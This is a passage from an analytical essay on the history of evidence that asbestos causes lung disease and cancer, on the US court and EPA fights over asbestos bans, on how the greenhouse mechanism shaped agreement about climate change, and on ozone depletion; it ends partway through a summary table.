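In February 1928 British factory inspectors learned of an asbestos worker in hospital with badly scarred lungs but no tuberculosis. They knew of only two earlier deaths that doctors had linked to the dust, and one of those patients also had tuberculosis. A survey of the industry in 1910–11 had found no serious hazard, and an animal experiment in 1912 had produced only mild scarring. The inspectors wanted to know whether the new case was an isolated one.

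Merewether and Price's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (1930) estimated that about 2,200 people in Britain worked in nearly pure asbestos dust. Merewether, a doctor, examined 363 of them and asked about their earlier jobs to rule out damage from other dusts. He found lung scarring in 95 of them, or 26%. David Ozonoff, writing on The Pump Handle, puts the rate at 80% among those with more than 20 years in the trade.

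The 26% figure is not a good estimate for the whole industry. Merewether deliberately chose many long-serving workers, which pushed the figure up. But all except one of the people he examined were still at work, so he missed anyone who had become too ill to work. Neither problem easily explains why the disease became so much more common with longer exposure.

The report also described a mechanism, in which scar tissue grows between the air sacs wherever the dust settles, then contracts and slowly constricts the healthy tissue around it. The lungs have a large reserve capacity, so workers notice nothing until they have lost most of it.

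An older theory of how dust causes disease had helped to hide the danger of asbestos. In other dusty trades, scarring and tuberculosis were associated with free crystalline silica and seemed absent where the silica was chemically bound to metals, as it is in asbestos. *Too little too late*, a history of the British regulations, also notes that medical research had concentrated on dusts containing free silica. Because the theory explained some diseases well, people were slower to notice another, as had happened with bad air and cholera.

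Ozonoff says Parliament acted within a year to control the dust and require medical examinations. There was little dispute about the cause of the scarring by then, at least in Britain.

American surveys were more reassuring, but misleadingly so. During the Second World War, researchers examined workers in four naval shipyards and found only three cases of asbestosis (lung scarring caused by asbestos) among the men who insulated pipes. They concluded that the work was safe if dust stayed below a recommended limit. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* points out that most of the workers had been exposed for less than five years. The survey was therefore too early to find much disease. The 1926 study of Ohio drivers and leaded petrol had the same weakness.

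### Eleven lung cancers instead of one

In the 1930s pathologists began to report lung cancers in people with asbestosis. The German researchers Nordmann and Sorge suggested that about 12% of asbestosis patients might develop lung cancer, and they produced lung tumours in mice that inhaled chrysotile. In 1943 the German government entitled workers with both asbestosis and lung cancer to compensation, according to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*. Greenberg (1999), in *A study of lung cancer mortality in asbestos workers*, says that German scientists already agreed by then that the link was causal. They had case reports and animal experiments, but no good comparison of death rates.

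In 1955 Richard Doll published a study of deaths among workers at an asbestos textile factory in Rochdale, in northern England, although the factory's owners had not wanted him to. He followed 113 men who had worked in dusty parts of the factory for at least 20 years and compared their deaths with the number expected from national rates for men. He found 39 deaths where 15.4 were expected, including 11 from lung cancer where 0.8 were expected.

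If the true expectation was 0.8, the chance of seeing 11 or more by luck is about one in a billion. Smoking can't explain the result either. By Cornfield's inequality, a confounder would have to be about 14 times as common among these men as among men in general to account for it. In Doll and Hill's 1950 hospital study, about 13% of the men without lung cancer smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, and 14 times 13% is more than 100%.

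All 11 men also had asbestosis, so Doll's figures could not show whether the fibres caused cancer directly or only by scarring the lungs.

These were textile workers in one factory, and a manufacturer could say that people who handled finished products were safe. In 1964 Irving Selikoff, a New York physician, published a study of 632 insulation workers with Jacob Churg and Cuyler Hammond, who had once set out to disprove the link between smoking and lung cancer. The men belonged to a union, whose records made them possible to trace. These are their deaths up to 1962:

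| Cause of death | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 6.0 | 42 |
| Mesothelioma | Almost none | 4 |
| Cancer of the stomach, colon or rectum | 9.7 | 29 |
| Other cancers | 15.7 | 20 |
| Asbestosis | Almost none | 12 |
| Everything else | 164.7 | 146 |

The last row shows that insulation workers died of ordinary causes slightly less often than other men. This helps to rule out the explanation that they were simply poorer or less healthy, since they should then have died more often of those causes too.

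### A tumour that few other people get

Mesothelioma grows in the thin lining around the lungs or abdomen. In the 1950s some pathologists doubted that it existed as a separate cancer. In February 1956 a pathologist in Johannesburg found a mesothelioma in a 36-year-old mine labourer who also had asbestosis. Meanwhile a doctor in Kimberley, near the crocidolite mines of the Cape, was seeing an unusual number of similar tumours in housewives, farmers, cattle herders, an insurance agent and an accountant, none of whom worked in an asbestos mine.

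Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand (1960), in *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province*, traced where 33 patients with mesothelioma had lived and worked since birth. Of these, 28 had some connection with the Cape asbestos field and four had worked with asbestos in industry. One patient, an accountant, had left the mining district at seven but had played on the asbestos dumps as a child. The family denied any exposure in only one case. Apart from these patients, pathologists had found no mesotheliomas in 10,000 lungs examined in Johannesburg over five years.

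Wagner and colleagues had listed cases without a comparison group. Almost anybody who grew up near the mines would have had some contact with asbestos, so something else in the district could have caused the tumours. They replied that, as far as they could tell, the four patients exposed to asbestos through industrial work had never been to the district. Three had insulated boilers or steam pipes, and one had made fireproof clothing.

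Newhouse and Thompson (1965) added the missing comparison group in a London study. Of 76 patients with mesothelioma, 40 had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, compared with 9 of 76 patients with other diseases. The odds of exposure were about eight times as high among the mesothelioma patients. Another 17 patients were suspected of having mesothelioma but turned out to have something else, and none of them had been exposed. This makes it less likely that the researchers found asbestos exposure in patients' histories because they expected to.

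The mechanism was still unclear. Wagner and colleagues called their own pathological evidence "not conclusive". They had looked at tissue from the tumours and from more than 100 people with asbestosis and seen no fibres beyond the elastic layer of the lung's lining, so the fibres did not seem to have reached the place where the cancer grew. Animal experiments had given mixed results. One had failed, another was useless because so many of the unexposed mice had tumours, and a third had produced tumours in rats only by injection.

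The link was convincing anyway because the tumour is so rare in people who have not been exposed. A 1989 study by Talcott and colleagues shows how much difference this makes. They followed a small group of men who had made cigarette filters containing crocidolite:

| Cancer | Expected | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.7 | 11 | 16 |
| Mesothelioma | 0.01 | 5 | 500 |

The filter makers had more lung cancers than mesotheliomas, but the mesotheliomas are stronger evidence. To explain them, a confounder would have to be at least 500 times as common among the filter makers as among other people, so at most one in 500 other people could have it. It would also have to multiply the risk by at least 500. Five cases are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but even two would have made it 200. A sceptic who accepts the diagnoses can propose little except another substance in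 the same factory, and that explanation becomes less plausible as the tumour is also found in miners, boiler workers and their families.

The disease's rarity helped to identify its cause only because not everyone had been exposed to asbestos. Just 12% of the London patients with other diseases had a history of exposure, so the contrast with patients who had the disease was much easier to see than it had been with cigarettes.

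A rare tumour also makes it easier to say what caused one person's illness. The share of cases attributable to the exposure is (*R* − 1)/*R*, which is 99.8% for a ratio of 500. For lung cancer among the filter makers, the share is about 94%, and a defendant can still blame the worker's cigarettes. Lawyers for a man with mesothelioma usually have to argue about whose asbestos he breathed rather than whether asbestos made him ill.

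### Fibres that immune cells cannot swallow

By the 1970s researchers suspected that the shape of the fibres mattered more than their chemistry. Mearl Stanton, a pathologist at the US National Cancer Institute, tested this by placing a standard dose of mineral particles directly on the lining of rats' lungs. In 1981 he and his colleagues reported on 72 experiments with several kinds of asbestos, glass fibres and other durable minerals. The number of tumours depended most closely on how many fibres were longer than 8 micrometres and no more than 0.25 micrometres wide. A human hair is roughly 70 micrometres wide. Quite different minerals caused tumours if they had fibres of this shape.

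Stanton's team put the fibres directly where the tumours grow, bypassing the nose, the airways and the lung's defences. The results therefore indicate what a fibre can do there, but not how many fibres reach that site when someone breathes dust.

This is roughly how scientists now explain the disease. How deep a fibre travels into the lungs depends mainly on its width, so a long fibre can reach the air sacs if it is thin. Immune cells called macrophages normally swallow foreign particles and carry them away, but they cannot enclose a fibre much longer than themselves. A macrophage that fails to enclose a fibre leaks corrosive chemicals and releases signals that attract more immune cells. The fibre stays in place, so the inflammation continues, sometimes for decades. The immune cells, and iron in some of the fibres, produce reactive forms of oxygen that damage the DNA of nearby cells. The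 fibres can also interfere with chromosomes when a cell divides. Some fibres move on to the lining of the lung, where the same things happen.

The thinnest fibres are at or below the limit of an ordinary light microscope, which may be why Wagner's team saw none in the lining.

The account still has gaps, including why most heavily exposed people never get mesothelioma. But it explains why the same dust can cause both scarring and cancer, and why the old distinction between free and bound silica was a poor guide to danger. On this account, a dangerous fibre is thin enough to breathe in, too long for a macrophage to swallow and durable enough to stay in the body.

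### The defence of white asbestos

The chrysotile industry used the requirement of durability to defend its product. Chrysotile loses magnesium in the body, especially in the acid inside macrophages, and its fibres then break into short pieces that the cells can remove. Amphibole fibres hardly dissolve. In experiments on rats, some of which chrysotile producers paid for, half the long chrysotile fibres disappeared within days or weeks, while long amphibole fibres remained for more than a year. Defenders of chrysotile conclude that it is safe, or at least safe enough with good dust control. They blame many of the cancers in chrysotile workers on amphiboles, which often contaminated the ore or were used in the same factories.

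Some of this fits the statistics. In 2000 John Hodgson and Andrew Darnton, of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, compared many studies of workers. They estimated that, for the same exposure, the risks of mesothelioma from chrysotile, amosite and crocidolite were in the ratio 1 to 100 to 500. The gap was much smaller for lung cancer, where amphiboles were perhaps 10 to 50 times as dangerous as chrysotile.

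But a hundredth of a very large risk can still be serious, and the lung cancer figures weaken the defence. Textile workers in Charleston, South Carolina, had a much higher risk of respiratory cancer than Quebec miners and millers with similar exposure, although the chrysotile came from the same source. *Adverse health effects of asbestos* calls this the "textile mystery" and mentions similar findings from Pennsylvania and Rochdale. Textile mills may have produced longer fibres, which would fit Stanton's results. Whatever the reason, mineral type alone does not determine the danger. The Rochdale men Doll studied had also worked mainly with chrysotile, though with some crocidolite, according to a British government table, *Summary of asbestos cohort study design characteristics*.

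Nobody can settle the exact ratios, because they depend on how much dust people breathed decades ago. Wang, Yano and colleagues followed 1,539 men from a chrysotile mine for 26 years in *Cancer Mortality in Chinese Chrysotile Asbestos Miners* (2013), and had to estimate fibre levels from old dust measurements. An error in that conversion would make chrysotile seem more or less potent than it is, even if the deaths were counted correctly.

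IARC reviewed the evidence again in 2012 and concluded that every commercial type of asbestos, including chrysotile, causes mesothelioma and cancers of the lung, larynx and ovary. Its panel considered the potency ratios but thought them very uncertain because the exposure data were poor. Even a reliable ratio of 1 to 500 would not have removed chrysotile from Group 1, because IARC's groups don't reflect the size of a danger.

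The rat experiments reasonably support the claim that chrysotile causes fewer mesotheliomas than crocidolite. They can't show how many cancers chrysotile causes in a factory, and studies of workers suggest it causes far too many to be called safe. The mechanism shifted the dispute from whether asbestos causes cancer to which types cause it and how much they cause.

### The American ban of 1989 and the ruling of 1991

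The EPA began work on asbestos in 1979 under the Toxic Substances Control Act. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 the agency ordered companies to stop making, importing and selling almost all asbestos products in three stages by 1997. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method of calculation, and cost $450–800 million.

Companies sued, and in October 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Smith (1991) accepted that asbestos is toxic and that breathing it at work can cause mesothelioma, asbestosis and lung cancer. The companies also complained that the EPA had treated chrysotile and amphibole fibres alike. The court rejected this complaint in a few sentences, because judging that evidence was the agency's job.

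The law required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. The agency had compared a total ban with doing nothing more, but had not worked out what warning labels or stricter workplace rules would achieve. The court also objected to the price of saving a life. These are some of the agency's figures for the first 13 years:

| Product | Lives saved | Cost, millions of dollars | Cost per life, millions of dollars |
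|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |

The average cost of the whole ban was far lower, at roughly $2–5 million per life saved. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved, and the court said it would have been tempted to uphold that part of the ban if the companies had disputed only the figures. But the EPA had not studied whether brakes without asbestos would cause more crashes, or whether the substitutes for asbestos might cause cancer. Smith wrote that such deaths would count as much as deaths from asbestos. The agency had also added some of its exposure estimates after the public hearings, when nobody could challenge them.

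The long delay between exposure and disease also hurt the EPA's case. The agency counted lives saved only up to 2000 and treated later ones as an additional benefit that it did not measure. Smith pointed out that a 20-year-old starting work would remain at risk for more than 30 years after the calculation ended. The agency may have understated the benefits, but the court would not let it use an unknown number of future lives to justify any cost, however high.

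The court struck down the ban except for new uses and for products that companies had stopped making before July 1989. Better estimates of exposure, of the effect of milder rules and of the risks of substitutes might have saved the rest of the ban. A better account of the mechanism would not have, because the court already accepted that asbestos causes cancer. Rothschild (2024) writes that the EPA then gave up trying to ban chemicals under the law, which people long considered unusable in practice.

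### The chrysotile rule of 2024

In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, though not when choosing what to do about it. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. These included brake parts, gaskets and the filters that some factories use to make chlorine. Companies have between a few months and several years to stop, depending on the use. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that the EPA considered weakening the rule in 2025 but decided against it that July.

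Chemical industry associations challenged the EPA's rule in court, arguing that it went too far for their industry and that the agency had not followed the procedures in the law. The steelworkers' union wanted more protection for workers during the phase-out, and public health groups and firefighters wanted a ban on more types and uses of asbestos. These arguments were about how far to regulate, but the dispute over chrysotile's potency continues outside the courts.

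The case returned to the Fifth Circuit, which dismissed every challenge on 19 November 2026 because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule injured them or their members (Engelhardt 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*). The rule therefore remains in force, but the court did not decide whether it was lawful. Two months earlier, the same court had struck down a similar EPA rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, because it rejected the agency's legal reasoning and use of evidence (Jones 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*).

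The firefighters had used statistics to argue that they were at risk, citing federal data in which firefighters had twice the general population's rate of mesothelioma. Gelman reports that the court called their claim of increased risk vague conjecture, because they had to show that harm to their members was certainly impending.

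## Did knowing the mechanism first speed agreement on climate change?

Physicists had worked out how carbon dioxide should warm the Earth decades before anyone could show that it was doing so, whereas in the disputes over smoking and asbestos, researchers counted the sick long before they could explain the disease. Knowing the mechanism first probably helped specialists agree on climate change in the 1990s, when the statistics were still fairly weak. It did much less to settle the political argument, which continues in the United States although both kinds of evidence are now strong.

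### How carbon dioxide warms the surface

The greenhouse effect works roughly like this:

1. Sunlight passes through the air fairly easily and warms the land and sea, which give off the energy as infrared radiation.
2. Water vapour, carbon dioxide and a few other gases absorb infrared at certain wavelengths and radiate it again in all directions. Nitrogen and oxygen, which make up most of the air, absorb hardly any.
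3. At the wavelengths that carbon dioxide absorbs strongly, radiation from the ground cannot escape directly. What reaches space comes from high in the atmosphere, where there is too little carbon dioxide overhead to stop it.
4. In the troposphere, the lowest 10–15 kilometres of the atmosphere, air gets colder with height, and colder air radiates less. Extra carbon dioxide means that radiation escapes from higher, colder air, so the Earth loses less energy than it receives from the sun.
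5. The Earth warms until it again loses as much as it receives.

John Tyndall, a physicist in London, established the second step in 1859. He passed heat radiation through a tube of gas and measured how much came out the other end. Dry air absorbed almost none of it, but water vapour and carbon dioxide absorbed a good deal. Tyndall suggested that changes in these gases might explain the ice ages.

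In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 5 or 6°C. He used measurements of infrared from the Moon to estimate how much infrared the air absorbs. He had no data showing that carbon dioxide was changing the climate.

### Was the absorption already saturated?

In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström published an experiment that seemed to refute Arrhenius. His assistant sent infrared through a tube of carbon dioxide, then removed a third of the gas, and hardly any more radiation got through. If a small amount of carbon dioxide already absorbed nearly all the radiation it could, adding more should make no difference. Water vapour also absorbs many of the same wavelengths, so the effect of adding carbon dioxide seemed even smaller.

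Even if no infrared from the ground reaches space, the upper air still radiates. Extra carbon dioxide moves the source of that radiation to higher, colder air, where there is very little water vapour to interfere. The objection misses this because it treats the atmosphere as a single sheet that either stops radiation or lets it through. Carbon dioxide also absorbs weakly at wavelengths on either side of its main band, where absorption is far from complete.

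Physicists didn't demonstrate this properly until the 1950s, when they had better measurements and computers. In 1956 Gilbert Plass calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3.6°C of warming. Many scientists had assumed that the oceans would take up nearly all the carbon dioxide from burning fuel. But in 1958 Charles Keeling began measuring the gas in the air in Hawaii and found that its concentration rose every year. The concentration was about 315 parts per million when he started and is now above 425.

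For about half a century, scientists had a broadly correct mechanism, but most rejected it because of a plausible mistake about one of its steps. Knowing the mechanism first did not speed agreement at that stage.

### A worked example

Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance that something causes before temperatures adjust, in watts per square metre. In 1998 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues fitted a simple formula to detailed calculations of how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared. If the concentration rises from *C*₀ to *C*, the forcing is:

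Δ*F* = 5.35 × ln(*C*/*C*₀)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The concentration before industrialisation was about 280 parts per million:

| Rise in carbon dioxide (parts per million) | *C*/*C*₀ | Forcing (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|---|
| 280 to 420 | 1.5 | 2.17 |
| 420 to 560 | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| 280 to 560 | 2 | 3.71 |

The second 140 parts per million adds less than the first, so Ångström was partly right that the effect weakens as the gas accumulates. But the effect never stops growing, and every doubling adds the same amount. *Modelling Coupled Oscillations of Volcanic CO2 Emissions and Glacial Cycles* (2017) expresses this logarithmic relationship as a change in height, in which more carbon dioxide makes the emitting layer higher and colder.

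A forcing of 3.71 watts per square metre can be converted into a rough temperature rise. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so it has to radiate about 1.5% more to restore the balance. Radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, measured from absolute zero, so a temperature rise of about 0.39% is enough. The Earth radiates to space as if it were at 255 degrees above absolute zero, or −18°C, and 0.39% of 255 is about 1°C.

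That leaves out feedbacks, the further changes that warming sets off. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker land and sea that absorb more sunlight. Clouds also change, and their effect is the hardest to calculate. Most scientific disagreement about how much the Earth will warm is about feedbacks, not the forcing formula.

### From one column of air to the Charney report

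In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald simulated a column of air from the ground to the stratosphere. They let rising air carry heat upwards, and let the air hold more water vapour as it warmed. In their simulation, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the surface by a little over 2°C and cooled the stratosphere. Jeevanjee (2026), in *Stratospheric cooling explained*, calls the cooling an initially surprising result that every later generation of climate models has reproduced.

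In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed the best available climate models. It estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C, and found "no reason to doubt that climate changes will result". The world was hardly warmer than in the 1940s, so the panel relied on physics and simulations. It thought the oceans could delay the warming by decades. The report's foreword warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

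Of these disputes, climate change is probably the best example of experts accepting a danger because of its mechanism. But they could infer much more from the mechanism about the direction of the change than about its size. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, still gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C only in 2021. Officials need to know the size of a danger to decide how much to spend on preventing it, as American health officials had said about smoking in 1961.

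### One planet and no comparison group

After the Charney report, scientists argued mainly about whether the warming had begun (detection) and what was causing it (attribution). Epidemiologists can compare smokers with non-smokers, but climate scientists have no second Earth without added greenhouse gases to compare with ours. Earth's temperature also varies with volcanic eruptions, the sun's brightness and slow exchanges of heat with the oceans.

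In 1988 James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the recent warming was not a natural variation. Many colleagues thought he was overconfident. Two years later the IPCC wrote in its first report that the warming so far was about the size models predicted, but also about the size of natural swings. It did not expect unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect for a decade or more.

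One difficulty was that burning coal also releases sulphur, which forms particles that reflect sunlight. In another case of masking, these particles had hidden part of the warming, and scientists needed measurements to find out how much.

Sceptics found a stronger argument in the satellite record. In 1990 Roy Spencer and John Christy published satellite temperatures for the lower atmosphere, and for some years their record showed little or none of the warming that the models predicted. Other researchers later discovered that the satellites had been losing height, and that Spencer and Christy had wrongly corrected for a drift in the time of day of the measurements. The corrected record showed warming. Scientists who trusted the mechanism had an extra reason to look for errors in the data. People can protect a bad theory in the same way, but anyone could check these errors without accepting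 the greenhouse effect.

### A cooling stratosphere over a warming surface

To identify the cause, researchers looked for fingerprints of greenhouse gases in the temperature records. The clearest is the one Manabe and Wetherald found. In the stratosphere, ozone absorbs ultraviolet light and warms the air, while carbon dioxide cools it by radiating infrared to space. Adding carbon dioxide increases that loss of heat, even as it traps more heat near the ground. Other causes would leave different patterns:

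| Cause | Troposphere | Stratosphere |
|---|---|---|
| More carbon dioxide | Warms | Cools, most strongly at the top |
| Brighter sun | Warms | Warms |
| Large volcanic eruption | Cools for a year or two | Warms for a year or two |
| Loss of ozone | Changes little | Cools, including the lower part |

The last row was a problem for many years because people were destroying ozone while adding carbon dioxide, so a cooler lower stratosphere was not good evidence for either cause. Jeevanjee says that scientists now have reliable satellite observations of the upper stratosphere, where ozone matters less, and can attribute the cooling there to carbon dioxide.

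Santer (2026), in *New Developments in “Fingerprint” Studies with Atmospheric Temperature*, describes how researchers test whether satellite data match the pattern that models predict from human influence. They score each year's data by how closely it resembles that pattern, then score thousands of simulated years without human influence in the same way. The satellite scores rose so much between 1986 and 2025 that Santer considers it virtually impossible for natural variation to have caused the trend.

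The models supply both the predicted pattern and the estimate of natural variation, which is a weakness. If they badly understated natural variation, the match would seem more remarkable than it is. But natural variation could explain the match only if it could warm the troposphere and cool the upper stratosphere for 40 years, and the natural patterns in Santer's analysis look quite different.

Scientists relied on this fingerprint well before they could fully explain it, as they had with the evidence on smoking. Models consistently predicted that doubling carbon dioxide would cool the top of the stratosphere by about 10°C and the bottom by almost nothing. According to Jeevanjee, nobody had a robust theory of the cooling's size and vertical pattern until Cohen, Pincus and Polvani published one in 2026, 59 years after the original prediction.

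### The IPCC's wording from 1995 to 2021

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so its wording is a fairly good record of what scientists could get officials to accept:

| Year | What the IPCC concluded | Probability it attached |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | None |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years | More than 66% |
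| 2007 | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | More than 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence was extremely likely the dominant cause of that warming | More than 95% |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Stated as a fact |

Scientists' understanding of the basic mechanism hardly changed between 1995 and 2021. Most of the increase in confidence came from detection and attribution, as the warming grew, the records became longer and researchers improved their estimates of natural variation. But the mechanism helps to explain why the IPCC could say anything about the cause in 1995. The world had warmed by only 0.3 to 0.6°C since the late 19th century, and two quantities rising together is poor evidence that one causes the other. In terms of Bayes' rule, climate scientists had high prior odds that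 carbon dioxide would cause warming, so they needed less statistical evidence than Doll and Hill had needed in 1950.

The 1995 conclusion still provoked an attack on Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the chapter it was based on. In the *Wall Street Journal*, the physicist Frederick Seitz accused the IPCC of changing the chapter after scientists had approved it, in order to hide their doubts. Santer replied that he had revised it in response to reviewers, as the rules required. Seitz had previously advised the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds on its medical research programme.

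Direct evidence of the increase in forcing came later. Feldman and colleagues (2015) used instruments in Oklahoma and Alaska to measure the infrared radiation coming down from clear skies at each wavelength. They isolated the part due to carbon dioxide by using temperature and humidity measurements to calculate how much of the radiation came from other sources. Between 2000 and 2010, the concentration of carbon dioxide rose by 22 parts per million, and its forcing at the surface rose by about 0.2 watts per square metre at both sites. Myhre's formula gives about 0.3 for the same rise, but it describes the energy balance higher in the atmosphere, so the figures need not match.

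Feldman and colleagues had observed in the field one step by which emissions cause warming, much as the Turin experiment had traced lead from petrol into blood. But the IPCC had already put the probability that humans were the main cause of warming above 95%. The measurement confirmed what specialists believed, so it came too late to persuade many of them.

### The American reversal

Fossil fuel companies, like tobacco companies, accepted more in private than in public. In 1995 advisers to the Global Climate Coalition, which represented industries including oil, coal and cars, wrote in a draft paper for its members that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions is "well established and cannot be denied". The coalition could accept this and still argue, as it stressed in public, that nobody knew how much warming to expect.

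In 2022, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that climate change was a major threat to the country. Some researchers have tried to narrow this partisan gap by teaching people the greenhouse mechanism.

The EPA regulated greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, the same law it had used against lead. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act covers these gases. In its endangerment finding of December 2009, the agency concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that emissions from new vehicles contribute to the danger.

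On 29 July 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw the finding. The same day, the Department of Energy released *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025), a report by five scientists whom Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen, including Spencer and Christy. The report accepted that carbon dioxide causes warming, but argued that the warming seems to do less economic damage than people believe and that American policies would have an undetectably small direct effect on the global climate.

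The report also disputed the stratospheric fingerprint, saying that the stratosphere had warmed since 2000 and that climate models did not show this. Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2026) replied in *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* that the claim overlooked most of the stratosphere. Cooling had weakened in the lowest part, largely because the ozone layer was recovering, but the middle and upper parts had kept cooling strongly.

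Steven Koonin, another of the five, made an even stronger version of the claim in a talk, where he showed a graph in which the tropical lower stratosphere warmed by about 0.27°C a decade. According to *Koonin’s Temperature of the LOL Stratosphere* (2026), a scornful post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, the observed trend is within 0.1°C of zero, and Christy confirmed that the graph's data were wrong. The graph was not in the department's report.

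In September 2025 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, published their own review and called the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases "beyond scientific dispute". The Environmental Defense Fund's *National Academies of Science Report* (2025) quotes the Academies' conclusion that the 2009 finding "was accurate, has stood the test of time" and now has stronger support. In January 2026 a federal court ruled that the Energy Department's group had broken the law on open meetings, public records and balanced membership, according to a timeline from Harvard EELP, the university's environmental and energy law programme.

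The EPA withdrew the finding anyway in February 2026 and repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, but it changed its reasons. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, report that the agency dropped the scientific argument and said in a footnote that it was not relying on the Energy Department's report. Environmentalists had warned that the agency could lose in court if it ignored the National Academies. The scientific evidence probably made the scientific argument too risky to use, but it did not change the decision.

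The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) says the agency's administrator still had concerns about the science but was not making a new finding about it. The agency argued that the relevant part of the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It also argued that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would affect global temperature and sea level too little to matter. In *Eliminating the Foundation*, Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) object that this second argument is itself a scientific conclusion.

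The agency also reads the law as requiring more than an "attenuated chain of causation" between emissions and danger, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *EPA Withdraws Endangerment Finding, Rescinds Vehicle GHG Emission Standards*. This objection is to the number of links in the chain, so better evidence for each link would not answer it. But in the leaded petrol case of 1976, the judges did not require the EPA to prove every step.

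Cost does not explain the repeal very well either. Guillén and Chemnick found that the agency, in its main analysis, estimated that the repeal would save $1.3 trillion through 2055 but cost almost $1.5 trillion, mostly for fuel and vehicle upkeep, before counting any damage from climate change.

States, cities and campaign groups have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. Jones (2026), in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, reports that the case was still pending on 19 November 2026. The repeal applies to vehicles. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, reports that the EPA's separate finding for power plants was still in place in August. The agency has since repealed some of its carbon limits for power plants, and opponents are challenging this change in court too.

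### The ozone layer

Governments acted much faster to protect the ozone layer, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light. Here too the mechanism came first. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. Each atom then attacks ozone:

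Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The chlorine reactions Molina and Rowland had proposed could not alone explain such a large loss at the height where it occurred. Some researchers suspected additional chlorine reactions on icy clouds, and others blamed changing winds or the sun.

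| Decision | What people knew at the time |
|---|---|
| 1978: the United States bans CFCs in most spray cans | The proposed mechanism had laboratory support, but nobody had measured a loss of ozone due to CFCs |
| September 1987: governments sign the Montreal Protocol and agree to halve CFC use by 1999 | Ozone was disappearing over Antarctica, but scientists still disagreed about why |
| March 1988: DuPont, the largest producer, says it will stop making CFCs | Aircraft data had linked the Antarctic loss to chlorine, and ozone had also declined over northern countries |

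The negotiators signed the protocol before the crucial aircraft measurements were available. On the day they signed, 16 September 1987, a NASA plane flew into the ozone hole and found that chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations, rose sharply where ozone fell. NASA announced the results two weeks later. The negotiators had left the hole out of their discussions because its cause was uncertain, and relied instead on forecasts of future ozone losses.

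DuPont promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were a danger to health. But in early March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international scientific panel reported the northern ozone losses, and nine days later the company changed its position. The timing suggests that the measurements influenced the decision, but DuPont was also developing substitutes to sell, and the protocol was about to limit its CFC business anyway.

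## Did mechanisms decide these disputes?

Mechanisms helped convince specialists in the disputes over smoking, leaded petrol, asbestos and climate change, but there is little sign that they determined when governments acted or companies gave in. Specialists usually agreed once they had strong statistics and part of a mechanism or, for climate change, a strong mechanism and fairly weak statistics. Governments and companies responded at least as much to costs, lawsuits and available substitutes.

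### What people knew at the time

Some of these dates are a matter of judgement, because specialists seldom agree all at once and some industries never made a clear admission:

| Dispute | Event | Statistical evidence by then | Mechanistic evidence by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Specialists agree, late 1950s | Strong | Partial: carcinogens in smoke, abnormal cells in smokers' airways |
| | Congress requires warning labels, 1965 | Strong | Partial |
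| | American companies concede, 1997–99 | Overwhelming | Detailed: damage to the p53 gene |
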